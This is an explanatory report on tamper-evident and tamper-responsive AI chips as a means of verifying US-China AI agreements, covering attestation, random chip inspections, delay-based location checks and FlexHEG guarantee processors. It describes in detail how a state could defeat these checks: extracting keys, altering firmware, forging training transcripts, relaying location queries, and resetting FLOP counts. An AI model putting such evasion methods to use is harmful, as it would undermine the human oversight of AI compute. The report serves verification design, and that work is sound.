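# Tamper-Evident AI Chips and the Verification of International AI Agreements

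## What a treaty verifier would check, and why tampering matters

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of machine learning. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of them, the chips are expensive, and only a handful of companies make them. For these reasons, several researchers have proposed that states use the chips to check one another's compliance with an agreement limiting AI development. Each chip would keep a record of its work, or reply to queries about its location, and an inspector would examine the result. But the inspected party would own the chips and could open them. Physical interference with a tamper-evident chip leaves a mark that an inspector can find.

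The usual comparison with nuclear arms control holds only in part. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel and bomb material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has still managed to check what states do with them. Inspectors can sample uranium, but in an AI data centre, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation.

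Shavit calls the party that checks compliance the Verifier and the party that wants to demonstrate it the Prover. Under a treaty between two powers, each state would play both roles. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish what a Verifier can learn alone from what it can learn only with the Prover's help. Satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a rival's data centres and power supply, but they cannot reliably reveal what the machines inside are computing. Checking a rule about computation therefore requires evidence from the Prover.

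### Three rules and the evidence for each

A *compute cap* would limit the total computing power that a party may hold or use, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited warships by displacement. To check holdings, a verifier would count chips, weighted by speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), provides a unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the speed of one Nvidia H100, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. To check use, a verifier would read a running count of operations on each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a small secure processor beside the main chip that could keep this count.

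A *training-run limit* restricts the computation that goes into any single model, so a usage count can't show whether a party has obeyed it. A Prover could use a year's operations on one large model or a thousand small ones, and the counters would show the same total. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². The ban on further training of existing models would start at 10²³. The main limit is deliberately low; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

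The Verifier needs a way to tie a chip to a particular model, and a *weight snapshot* would provide one. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the snapshot records the portion of them in the chip's memory at a random moment. The Prover would then have to account for the training that produced those numbers. This requirement is the core of Shavit's proposal.

The third rule is a *duty to declare where chips are*. Under the same draft treaty, each party would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A chip could support the declaration by sending a signed reply to a message from a server at a known place. The server times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits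 how far away the chip can be. This method can show the chip's general area but can't identify the building.

### Attestation

Counts, snapshots and location replies are only data, so the Prover could falsify them. The standard remedy is attestation, in which the chip signs the data it reports with a secret key that the owner is not supposed to have.

1. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip and gives the Verifier a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them.
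2. The Verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the Prover cannot replay an old answer.
3. Protected circuitry in the chip reads off the fact in question, for instance a digital fingerprint of the software or the value of a counter. It attaches the random number and signs the whole with the secret key.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

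*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, describes the aim as convincing a third party that a specified program is running on hardware controlled by an untrusted operator. A treaty verifier needs exactly this assurance. But a valid signature proves only that the signer had access to the key, and an owner who extracts the key can sign anything on any machine. The Prover could then move the chip to a secret site and leave a cheap computer in the declared building to answer in its place.

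H100s already contain a private key, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, though they admit it is hard to be confident. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of their work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designers of current chip security did not have in mind a well-resourced attacker who extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart wrote for the same institute, so this agreement is hardly a second opinion. *Trusted execution environments* (TEEs) are protected areas of a processor that commonly provide attestation. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a more independent source from the cryptocurrency world, describes current TEEs as insecure against physical attack.

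The owner could also leave the key in place and alter the circuitry or firmware that does the reading, so that a genuine key signs a false count. Or the flaw might be there from the factory. Attestation assumes an honest manufacturer, and Shavit raises the possibility that a chipmaker and a Prover collude on firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging. This is a realistic concern between the United States and China, since each would suspect the other of pressuring its own companies.

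Unlike a remote hacker, who has to get past a network, a chip's owner has time to take chips to a laboratory, ruin a few dozen while learning how to open them, and then open the one that matters. According to Shavit, hardware-security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat both attestation and the mechanisms that restrict a chip to approved firmware.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-responsive, tamper-proof

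Shavit's solution depends on a second observation, that most such attacks physically damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. This is a judgement about hardware attacks in general, not the result of a trial on AI chips. If it is correct, the Verifier can accept chips that a state is able to break into, provided the state cannot do so without leaving detectable damage.

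*Tamper-evident* protection builds on this by keeping a lasting mark of interference in seals, special packaging or the chip's own structure. The Verifier learns of the attack only when an inspector examines that chip, perhaps months later. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, regarded tamper evidence as a promising and relatively feasible next step for AI chips (CNAS, 2024).

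*Tamper-responsive* hardware detects interference as it happens and reacts, typically by erasing the secret key, as in proposals for a sensor-lined enclosure around the chip. The Verifier then finds out much sooner, at the next query, because a chip without its key cannot produce a valid reply. But a chip may also stop replying because it has burned out or lost power, so someone has to inspect it in person.

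*Tamper-proof* hardware would withstand all interference, so the Verifier could trust every signed report without checking for tampering. Nobody has shown that any chip has this property against a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges. Authors also use the term loosely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "tamper-proof enclosure", but Scher and Thiergart describe such an enclosure as a box that destroys the chip when someone interferes with it, which strictly makes it tamper-responsive.

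Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say a Verifier could do without a chip register and its random inspections only under three conditions. Every device would have to be perfectly tamper-proof or disable itself beyond repair if tampered with, the mechanism would have to block every violation, and there would have to be no unprotected chips that raised concern. They think states are very unlikely to meet these conditions when they first come to rely on such hardware.

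### The covert adversary

Whether a mark found months later is useful depends on what kind of cheater the Verifier faces. Shavit assumes a *covert adversary*, a term from cryptography for a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. CNAS places this covertly adversarial setting between minimally and openly adversarial ones.

A crude model shows why late evidence can deter such a party. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *L* the loss on detection and *q* the chance of detection. If a party caught cheating forfeits the gain, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, so the threat of detection deters cheating once *q* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). The Verifier therefore needs a chance of detection above 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and above 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

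Detecting a violation may not take away what the cheat gained. Shavit notes that after a prohibited training run, the developer can copy the weights without anyone detecting it. Finding a broken seal in March does not undo a model trained in January. If the cheat keeps the gain *G* whether or not it is caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever *G* > *qL*, where *q* is the probability of detection and *L* is the loss if caught. When the gain exceeds the loss, even certain detection does not deter cheating. Tamper evidence therefore suits a treaty in which the forbidden advantage builds slowly, or in which the other parties can still impose a heavy penalty afterward. It is poorly suited to a race that one illicit model might decide.

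Tamper evidence gives no leverage over a party ready to break the treaty openly. Aarne and Petrie state that verification cannot physically prevent a violation or force anyone to keep verifying. A Prover can expel the inspectors and continue training. Shavit would treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt, so the Verifier would at least learn of the break at once, but the response would then have to be sanctions or force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gathers chips into declared facilities, partly so that the other parties could disable them more easily if this happened.

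Even the covert case needs hardware that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues adopted an estimate from early 2024 that ideal on-chip mechanisms able to hold up in a covertly adversarial setting would take two to five years to develop. Writing in late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so they counted the two to five years from their own time of writing.

### Declared chips and undeclared clusters

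All of this applies only to chips the Verifier knows about. A seal gives no information about a chip missing from the register, and a Prover with an *undeclared cluster*, a group of AI chips it has not reported, does not need to tamper with anything.

Scher and colleagues offer rough judgements of whether a state could hide clusters of different sizes. They also calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The right-hand column extends that calculation to larger clusters, assuming that efficiency does not fall as they grow.

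| Cluster (H100s) | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably also fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Below this size, possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

Taken together, the two columns show that a cluster of 1,000 chips, which intelligence services might or might not notice, could break the draft's main limit in under a fortnight. A treaty with a limit that low cannot rely on finding secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than 20 plants fabricate the advanced ones. They thought a search might find data centres with more than about 50,000 chips, a more cautious figure than the later draft's 10,000.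 Nobody has tested either estimate. Tracking from the factory also does little about the millions of AI chips that already exist, which, as far as they knew, no central register covered.

Chips can also move from one category to the other. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that lets some of its declared chips "go missing" and diverts them to a secret data centre. This excuse is plausible only if chips do sometimes get lost, so better bookkeeping makes it less believable. The draft treaty partly addresses the problem by counting broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

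### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

No treaty of this kind exists. The draft by Scher and colleagues is a research institute's proposal, and it concedes that the political will is lacking. What the two governments have is a set of talks. They agreed to start a new round on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September they went further. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and of a communication channel for AI incidents. (The American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese has "AI", because President Trump prefers that name for the whole technology.)

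At a further summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

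Public accounts of these agreements mention no inspections, no register of chips and no limit on training. Chip records would do little to verify the most specific commitment, which concerns military decisions. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. They consider rules on computation in data centres unverifiable today, but verifiable after the same five years of effort.

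## Checking a training limit by inspecting a sample of chips

A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. A Verifier can catch the run by finding a single chip that took part, so it does not have to examine every chip the Prover owns. Shavit therefore relies on random inspections, which have a precedent in arms control. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

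### From the factory to the inspection

Shavit's procedure starts at each chip factory, where monitors count the advanced chips that leave. If a chip goes missing on the way to its buyer, whoever held it last is responsible. A register then links the chip's identity number to its owner, who must report any resale or loss. The Verifier later draws its sample from this register.

The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, briefly freezes the chip at unpredictable times and saves a snapshot of the weights to the Prover's own storage. If the times were predictable, the Prover could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware also computes a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same data will reproduce, and stores it in memory that only the firmware can write to. The weights stay secret, but the Prover can't present different ones later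 because they wouldn't match the hash.

The Verifier then draws its sample. An inspector visits the data centre, or the Prover removes sensitive parts such as storage and ships the chips to a neutral site. The inspector first confirms each chip's serial number to make sure that the Prover has presented the chip the Verifier asked for and has not secretly sold it.

A label alone is weak evidence that equipment is genuine. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Justice, March 2026) reports an indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had replica servers set out for inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. One of the men has since pleaded guilty and another denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).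 With this case in mind, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, advise inspectors to test that equipment works and to examine labels for tampering. Shavit's inspector could also read the serial number electronically from the chip, which is impossible with a replica that doesn't work.

Next the inspector reads the log. For every hash in it, the Prover must supply a matching *training transcript*, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model saved during training. At first the Prover submits the transcript only in hashed form. The two parties then test it on a small, isolated cluster that both trust. The Prover loads the real transcript, and the cluster checks it against the submitted hashes. Starting from one saved copy of the model, the cluster repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result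 with the chip's snapshot. The result only has to be close to the snapshot, because hardware noise makes even identical runs diverge. If the transcript passes, the Verifier can work out how many FLOP the run took without seeing the weights or the data.

All of this assumes that the firmware logged honestly. A Prover that alters a chip could switch off the logging during a forbidden run and later present a log that lists only permitted work. The hashes would be real and the transcripts would match. Only the inspector's last task, looking for physical tampering, can expose this. (A Prover might also load older firmware that never logged anything, which takes no physical attack. Shavit suggests that chips refuse such versions, and that they attest to their firmware well before an inspection.)

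### The size of the sample

Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect in each round:

*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *φ*(1 − e^(−*f*·*T*ₘ)))] · *T*ₘ/*T*, where *φ* = *H*/(*aTC*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | FLOP above which a training run counts as large | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |
| *a* | FLOP that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (roughly an H100) |
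| *C* | Chips the Prover owns | 10 million |
| *T* | Days over which the Prover spends *H* FLOP on the run | 30 |
| *T*ₘ | Days between rounds of inspection | 30 |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *p* | Chance of catching the run that the Verifier wants | 0.9 |
| *φ* | Share of the Prover's chips that take part | 0.0049 |
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each round | 494 |

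Shavit took the size of this run from a 2022 projection by Hoffmann and colleagues for a model with a trillion parameters. One chip contributes *aT* FLOP in 30 days, so the run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, or about 49,000, which is 0.49% of the stock. A chip from the run provides useful evidence only if it logged a snapshot. Chips log snapshots at random, once every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip logs none in 30 days is e⁻³, or about 5%. Each random draw therefore has a probability of 0.0049 × 0.95, or 0.00466, of producing evidence. The chance that *s* draws all miss is (1 − 0.00466)^*s*, which falls to 10% when *s* reaches 494. Over a year, this comes to about 6,000 inspections.

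The factor *T*ₘ/*T* accounts for longer runs. If a Prover used fewer chips for more months, each draw would be less likely to include one of them, but the Verifier would get more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that making a run up to a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the work over more chips for a shorter time, in the hope that many will log nothing, makes detection more likely, because about the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips. Collusion is a bigger problem, because if a government has twenty companies each lend a few chips to one run, the Verifier has to treat all their chips as a single stock and inspect many more of them.

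The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2*H*. A snapshot shows how far training had progressed when it was taken, so any snapshot from the first *H* FLOP could also have come from a legal run. A Prover that stops just past *H* therefore leaves almost no incriminating snapshots. A run of 2*H* uses another *H* FLOP beyond the limit, and the formula gives the chance of catching a snapshot from that second half. Treaty drafters can make the guarantee start at the treaty's actual limit by setting *H* to half of it, but this requires about twice as many inspections. Shavit doubts that smaller overshoots matter much, since models improve slowly with extra computation.

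### The calculation with 2026 figures

Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but the stock has since passed ten million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million around the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reports in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the stock may now be about 50 million. An Epoch AI estimate quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly* puts Chinese companies' holdings at roughly 1.16 million at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power abroad. As of mid-2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

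These figures can go directly into the formula, because *a* and *C* appear in it only as a product, the stock's total speed. The match is approximate, since Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations and Shavit counts 16-bit ones. If a stock mixes fast and slow chips, the Verifier should sample them in proportion to their speed. The table sets *H* to half the size of the run, so that the guarantee covers the run, and keeps Shavit's other values.

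| Stock (H100-equivalents) | Inspections a month to catch a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Inspections a month to catch a run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, end of 2025 (1.16 million) | 28 | 15,000 |
| World, end of 2025 (20 million) | 500 | 250,000 |
| World, late 2026 (about 50 million) | 1,250 | 630,000 |

Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking for training runs the size of Grok 4's would take about 15 inspectors worldwide. Enforcing the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would take about 7,600. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

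To get the same assurance, China would also have to inspect at least twelve times as many chips in American hands as the United States would in Chinese hands. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

Inspection gets easier for a Verifier over time only if the limit rises. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues and the chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the number of inspections needed to catch a frontier-sized run will halve every year, while the number needed to catch a run at a fixed limit will grow 2.6-fold.

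### When an inspector overlooks the damage

Shavit's formula has no term for an inspector who examines an altered chip and notices nothing. The extension below, which is not part of Shavit's proposal, adds one. Suppose the Prover alters every chip in the run so that none logs a snapshot, and let *q* be the chance that an inspector who examines an altered chip detects the alteration. Each draw then exposes the run with probability *φq*, and with *T* = *T*ₘ the formula becomes

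*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *φq*)

In the worked case, a perfect inspector (*q* = 1) has to examine 469 chips a month, slightly fewer than 494, because an altered chip is evidence whether or not it logged a snapshot. The number rises to about 940 at *q* = 0.5 and about 4,700 at *q* = 0.1. Altering a chip from the run lowers the Prover's risk whenever *q* is below 0.95, because an unaltered chip exposes the Prover 95% of the time.

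These numbers, which look manageable, assume that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting tampering, but that may not be true of seals. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an attacker can practise in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. A Prover would then either have a method that works on nearly every chip or not cheat at all.

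If an average *q* of 0.5 means that each inspection has an independent 50% chance of success, 940 chips are enough. If it instead means there is an even chance that the Prover has a method that defeats every seal, the chance of detection can't rise above 50%, even if inspectors examine all 10 million chips. The Verifier's best defence against this is to use several kinds of seal and some tests that the Prover doesn't know about and so can't practise against. Shavit notes that the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret.

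### Whether attacks leave visible damage

The value of *q* depends on Shavit's claim about visible damage. Even if most attacks leave visible damage, the Prover can choose one that doesn't. Shavit mentions side-channel attacks, which infer a chip's secret key from signs such as how long its calculations take. These attacks need not damage the chip, and a Prover with the key can forge logs.

Sabotage in the factory is another exception. Cankaya cites researchers who altered chips during manufacture without adding circuitry or changing the layout, so that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal the change. An inspector looking for signs of later interference would find none, because the chip was already altered when it left the factory.

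Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, but their experience transfers poorly to AI chips. A seal on a container has to show whether someone opened the lid, while a seal on an AI chip has to survive heat, transport and repairs to the server around it, and still reveal interference with parts too small to see. Arms control work on electronics is more relevant but less encouraging. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic devices that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya treats seals as one useful layer among several and doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a highly capable state. In the draft, Cankaya therefore also assumes cameras, sensors or guards around the hardware.

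Shavit's claim is plausible for attacks that cut into a chip, but it does not give a value for *q*. Estimating *q* would require independent teams to try to alter sealed AI chips without leaving a trace, and to publish how often inspectors detected the changes.

### False alarms

Inspectors can also see tampering where there is none. If 1% of honest chips look suspicious, 6,000 inspections a year produce 60 disputes, or about five a month. A real violation on the scale of the worked case would put only two or three altered chips into a month's sample. The Verifier would have to distinguish these from the false alarms, and a cheating Prover could claim that they were false alarms too.

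Cankaya argues that deterrence weakens if the Prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, but that the agreement soon collapses if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. It leaves open what those steps would involve.

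A cheap first step would be to inspect the chip's neighbours. Training needs fast connections between chips, so the chips in a forbidden run would probably sit together. Suppose the inspector examines 20 more chips from the same cluster. If the Prover altered none of them and false alarms are independent, three or more will look suspicious only about once in a thousand cases. If the Prover altered the whole cluster and *q* is 0.5, about ten will look suspicious. A faulty batch of seals could also set off many alarms, so the parties should keep spare seals from every batch in neutral storage for comparison. Only cases that these checks leave unresolved would require laboratory analysis or further disclosure from the Prover about what the chips were doing.

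### What an intact log leaves unproved

If the seal is unbroken and the log is genuine, the Verifier knows what that chip did, but Shavit concedes that some chips will have to stay outside the system. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no straightforward way to tell from the chip which kind of job it is running. The run in the worked case needs only 0.49% of the stock, so exempting even 1% of the chips would leave room for two such runs at once.

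The training transcript is harder to check. A snapshot is a long list of numbers that does not show how much computation produced it, so the Verifier has to rely on the transcript, which the Prover writes. In a crude forgery, the Prover could claim that the weights were the random values from which training starts, or present one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the last ended. To counter both, Shavit requires every run to start from random values that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the Verifier can reproduce them.

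As of 2023, there was no proven defense against subtler forgeries. The method of repeating short stretches of training comes from research on *proof of learning*, in which a developer shows that it trained a particular model. Other researchers soon published ways to fool the original version. Shavit's Verifier faces a stronger opponent than that research assumed, because the Prover has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit leaves a solution as an open problem but says that it should accept true transcripts almost always, take little computation to run, and make any forgery that passes take a great deal of computation to produce.

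One promising approach is for the chip to log a hash of the settings and the training data before training starts, which commits the Prover to both. The Prover does not yet know what the snapshots will contain, so it can't devise a false history that leads to them. But this works only if the data exist before training begins. In online reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its training data as it learns, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the approach to that case.

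## Checking location and use without visiting the chips

In Shavit's scheme, a month passes between rounds of inspection, and every round needs the Prover's cooperation. A chip that answers queries over a network could report every day. Its responses could help a Verifier establish where it is and, with more elaborate hardware, what it has been computing.

### Timing a reply

The Verifier can check a chip's location by timing its signed reply to a trusted server. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message had at most 5 milliseconds to reach the chip. Light travels about 1,000 km through optical fibre in that time, or 1,500 km in a vacuum, which limits how far away the chip can be. A careful Verifier would use the larger figure as the limit, because a Prover could build a radio link, and radio waves travel through air nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

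An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't make it arrive sooner. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it or the network may be busy. The Verifier should repeat the query and keep the fastest time.

Precision depends on having servers nearby. Each extra millisecond of delay, including the time the chip spends computing its signature, adds 150 km to the radius at the speed of light in a vacuum. To confirm that a chip is within 50 km of a server, the Verifier needs a reply in a third of a millisecond. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but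 a Prover could move chips from a declared building to a secret one across town without changing the result. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS can't replace this method because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

Strictly speaking, the server measures the distance to the chip's key, which may not be in the chip's location. Suppose the Prover moves a chip 3,000 km and leaves a computer in the declared building to forward the queries. The detour adds at least 20 milliseconds, so the server can detect the move. But if the Prover extracts the chip's key and puts it on that computer, the computer can answer the queries itself without the extra delay.

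Tamper-responsive hardware would erase the key before an intruder reached it, so the Verifier would get no answer instead of a false one. The circuit that erases the key needs its own battery, or the intruder could cut the power first. If the Verifier queried each chip daily, it would notice the missing answer within a day, and an inspector could then ask to see that chip.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay checks give little information about chips still in transit or in warehouses. A chip has to be running and connected to reply, so a treaty would need a deadline for installing new chips, after which any failure to reply would require an explanation.

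### Counting operations across many chips

A chip can stay at its declared location and still be used in a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a proposal, FlexHEG, for monitoring use as well. An AI chip and its memory would sit inside a protective enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all data and instructions going in or out, as well as part of the AI chip's internal state. The processor's design would be open source so that rival states could examine it for hidden functions.

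*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a version in which the guarantee processor has direct access to the path the data take, so the Verifier doesn't have to trust what the AI chip reports about itself. One way to build this is to modify the network interface controller, which connects the chip to other machines. An outside company might be able to do that without the chipmaker's help.

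To enforce a training-run limit, the system has to add up the work of thousands of chips and attribute the total to one model. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations. The processors authenticate the messages they send one another to establish which chips are working together. They combine their detailed records into a single signed claim, for example that training a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The Verifier can check the claim without learning the exact total or how the developer built the model.

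This has an advantage over Shavit's training transcripts because the count grows while the model trains. Nobody has to reconstruct the run afterwards, and it doesn't matter if the model generates its own training data during the run.

The whole arrangement depends on the enclosure, because a Prover that opened some devices unnoticed could copy their keys and sign false reports. If 1% of the devices in a run falsely reported no work, the true total would be only about 1% above the reported one, assuming that all did equal shares. A false record of earlier training could hide far more. Developers save copies of a model and resume training from them, so each copy needs a record of the FLOP already spent on it. A single device with a stolen key might sign a record that labels a copy as new after 10²⁴ FLOP had been spent on it. The honest devices would then start counting from zero. The Verifier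 sees only the final claim, so it would not see the false record.

Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for verification if no one can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. That standard is too weak if one device can reset the count for all the others. The designers would then have to limit what any single device can authenticate, perhaps by having many devices countersign each saved copy.

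Deployment would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, protected chips would displace unprotected ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding separate components to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could detach them more easily.

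### Reporting work or refusing it

The guarantee processor could also act as a *compliance lock* and refuse or slow unapproved work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a simple version, in which chips operate only while they hold a licence. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might add such a lock to existing chips, with auditors renewing a licence only after receiving evidence of compliance. This lock would be only as secure as the chips it runs on.

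Reports, like seals, do not stop a state that openly leaves the treaty from using its chips. A lock would, at least until the state removed it. Petrie and Aarne therefore think that a binding promise about future work requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rule.

The lock also has to work quickly. In the FlexHEG proposal, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. A state that left the treaty just after an update could run its chips for three more months, long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete more than 70 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Expiry alone would come too late to enforce a limit that low, so the rule against large runs would already have to be in the chip.

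### Erasing the key or destroying the chip

Besides wiping the keys, a FlexHEG enclosure that detects tampering could blow a large number of microscopic fuses in the AI chip, which would permanently disable it. Wiping the keys is milder, because inspectors can examine the chip and install new keys if they find an innocent cause. But the chip can still compute, so a state that no longer cares about proving its compliance might use it again without the lock. Blowing the fuses prevents this, though every false alarm would then destroy a chip.

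If a state has one million chips that cost $30,000 each, and 0.1% of them trigger by mistake every year, 1,000 chips are affected annually. Destroying them would cost the state $30 million a year. Erasing their keys instead would let the state keep the chips but require 1,000 inspections, roughly a year's work for one inspector at Shavit's estimated rate. The $30 million is only 0.1% of what all the chips cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the acceptable extra cost of the whole system is 1–2% in typical cases, and 20% if political leaders strongly support it.

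The state could therefore afford a low, steady rate of false triggers, but perhaps not many at once. If an earthquake or a faulty batch of sensors set off 5% of the enclosures at the same time, the state would lose 50,000 chips worth $1.5 billion and might well suspect an attack.

False triggers could also help a Prover hide tampering. If they are independent and average 1,000 a year, the yearly count will typically vary by about 32 in either direction. An extra 100 triggers from opened chips would probably stand out, but only if both sides already knew the normal rate.

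### Who could shut the chips down

A government that depends on AI will want to know who else can lock its chips. Nvidia objected on similar grounds in August 2025, when some American policymakers wanted kill switches in exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's argument that such switches would give hackers a way in. That argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives, though the company has an obvious commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers.

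FlexHEG's designers try to address part of this worry by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But updates can change the guarantee processor's rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other bloc's chips. They mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

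Their main reply is to require several parties' approval. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed them, and those parties could include rival states. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then stop the other country's chips on its own authority.

The protection this gives depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If chips keep running until all the parties approve a shutdown, a state caught cheating can block the shutdown of its own chips. If chips stop unless all the parties approve a renewal, each state can disable the other's chips by withholding its signature. A smaller quorum avoids both problems only if the remaining signatories are neutral, and a treaty between two powers has no obvious third party that both would trust. Aarne and Petrie include a baseline set of rules to fall back on, which would make a deadlock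 less harmful, but the parties would still have to agree in advance on what work those rules permit.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device whenever their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor then can't authorise forbidden work on its own. But a bloc could lock the device by deliberately making its own processor give a different output.

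### How far the hardware has come

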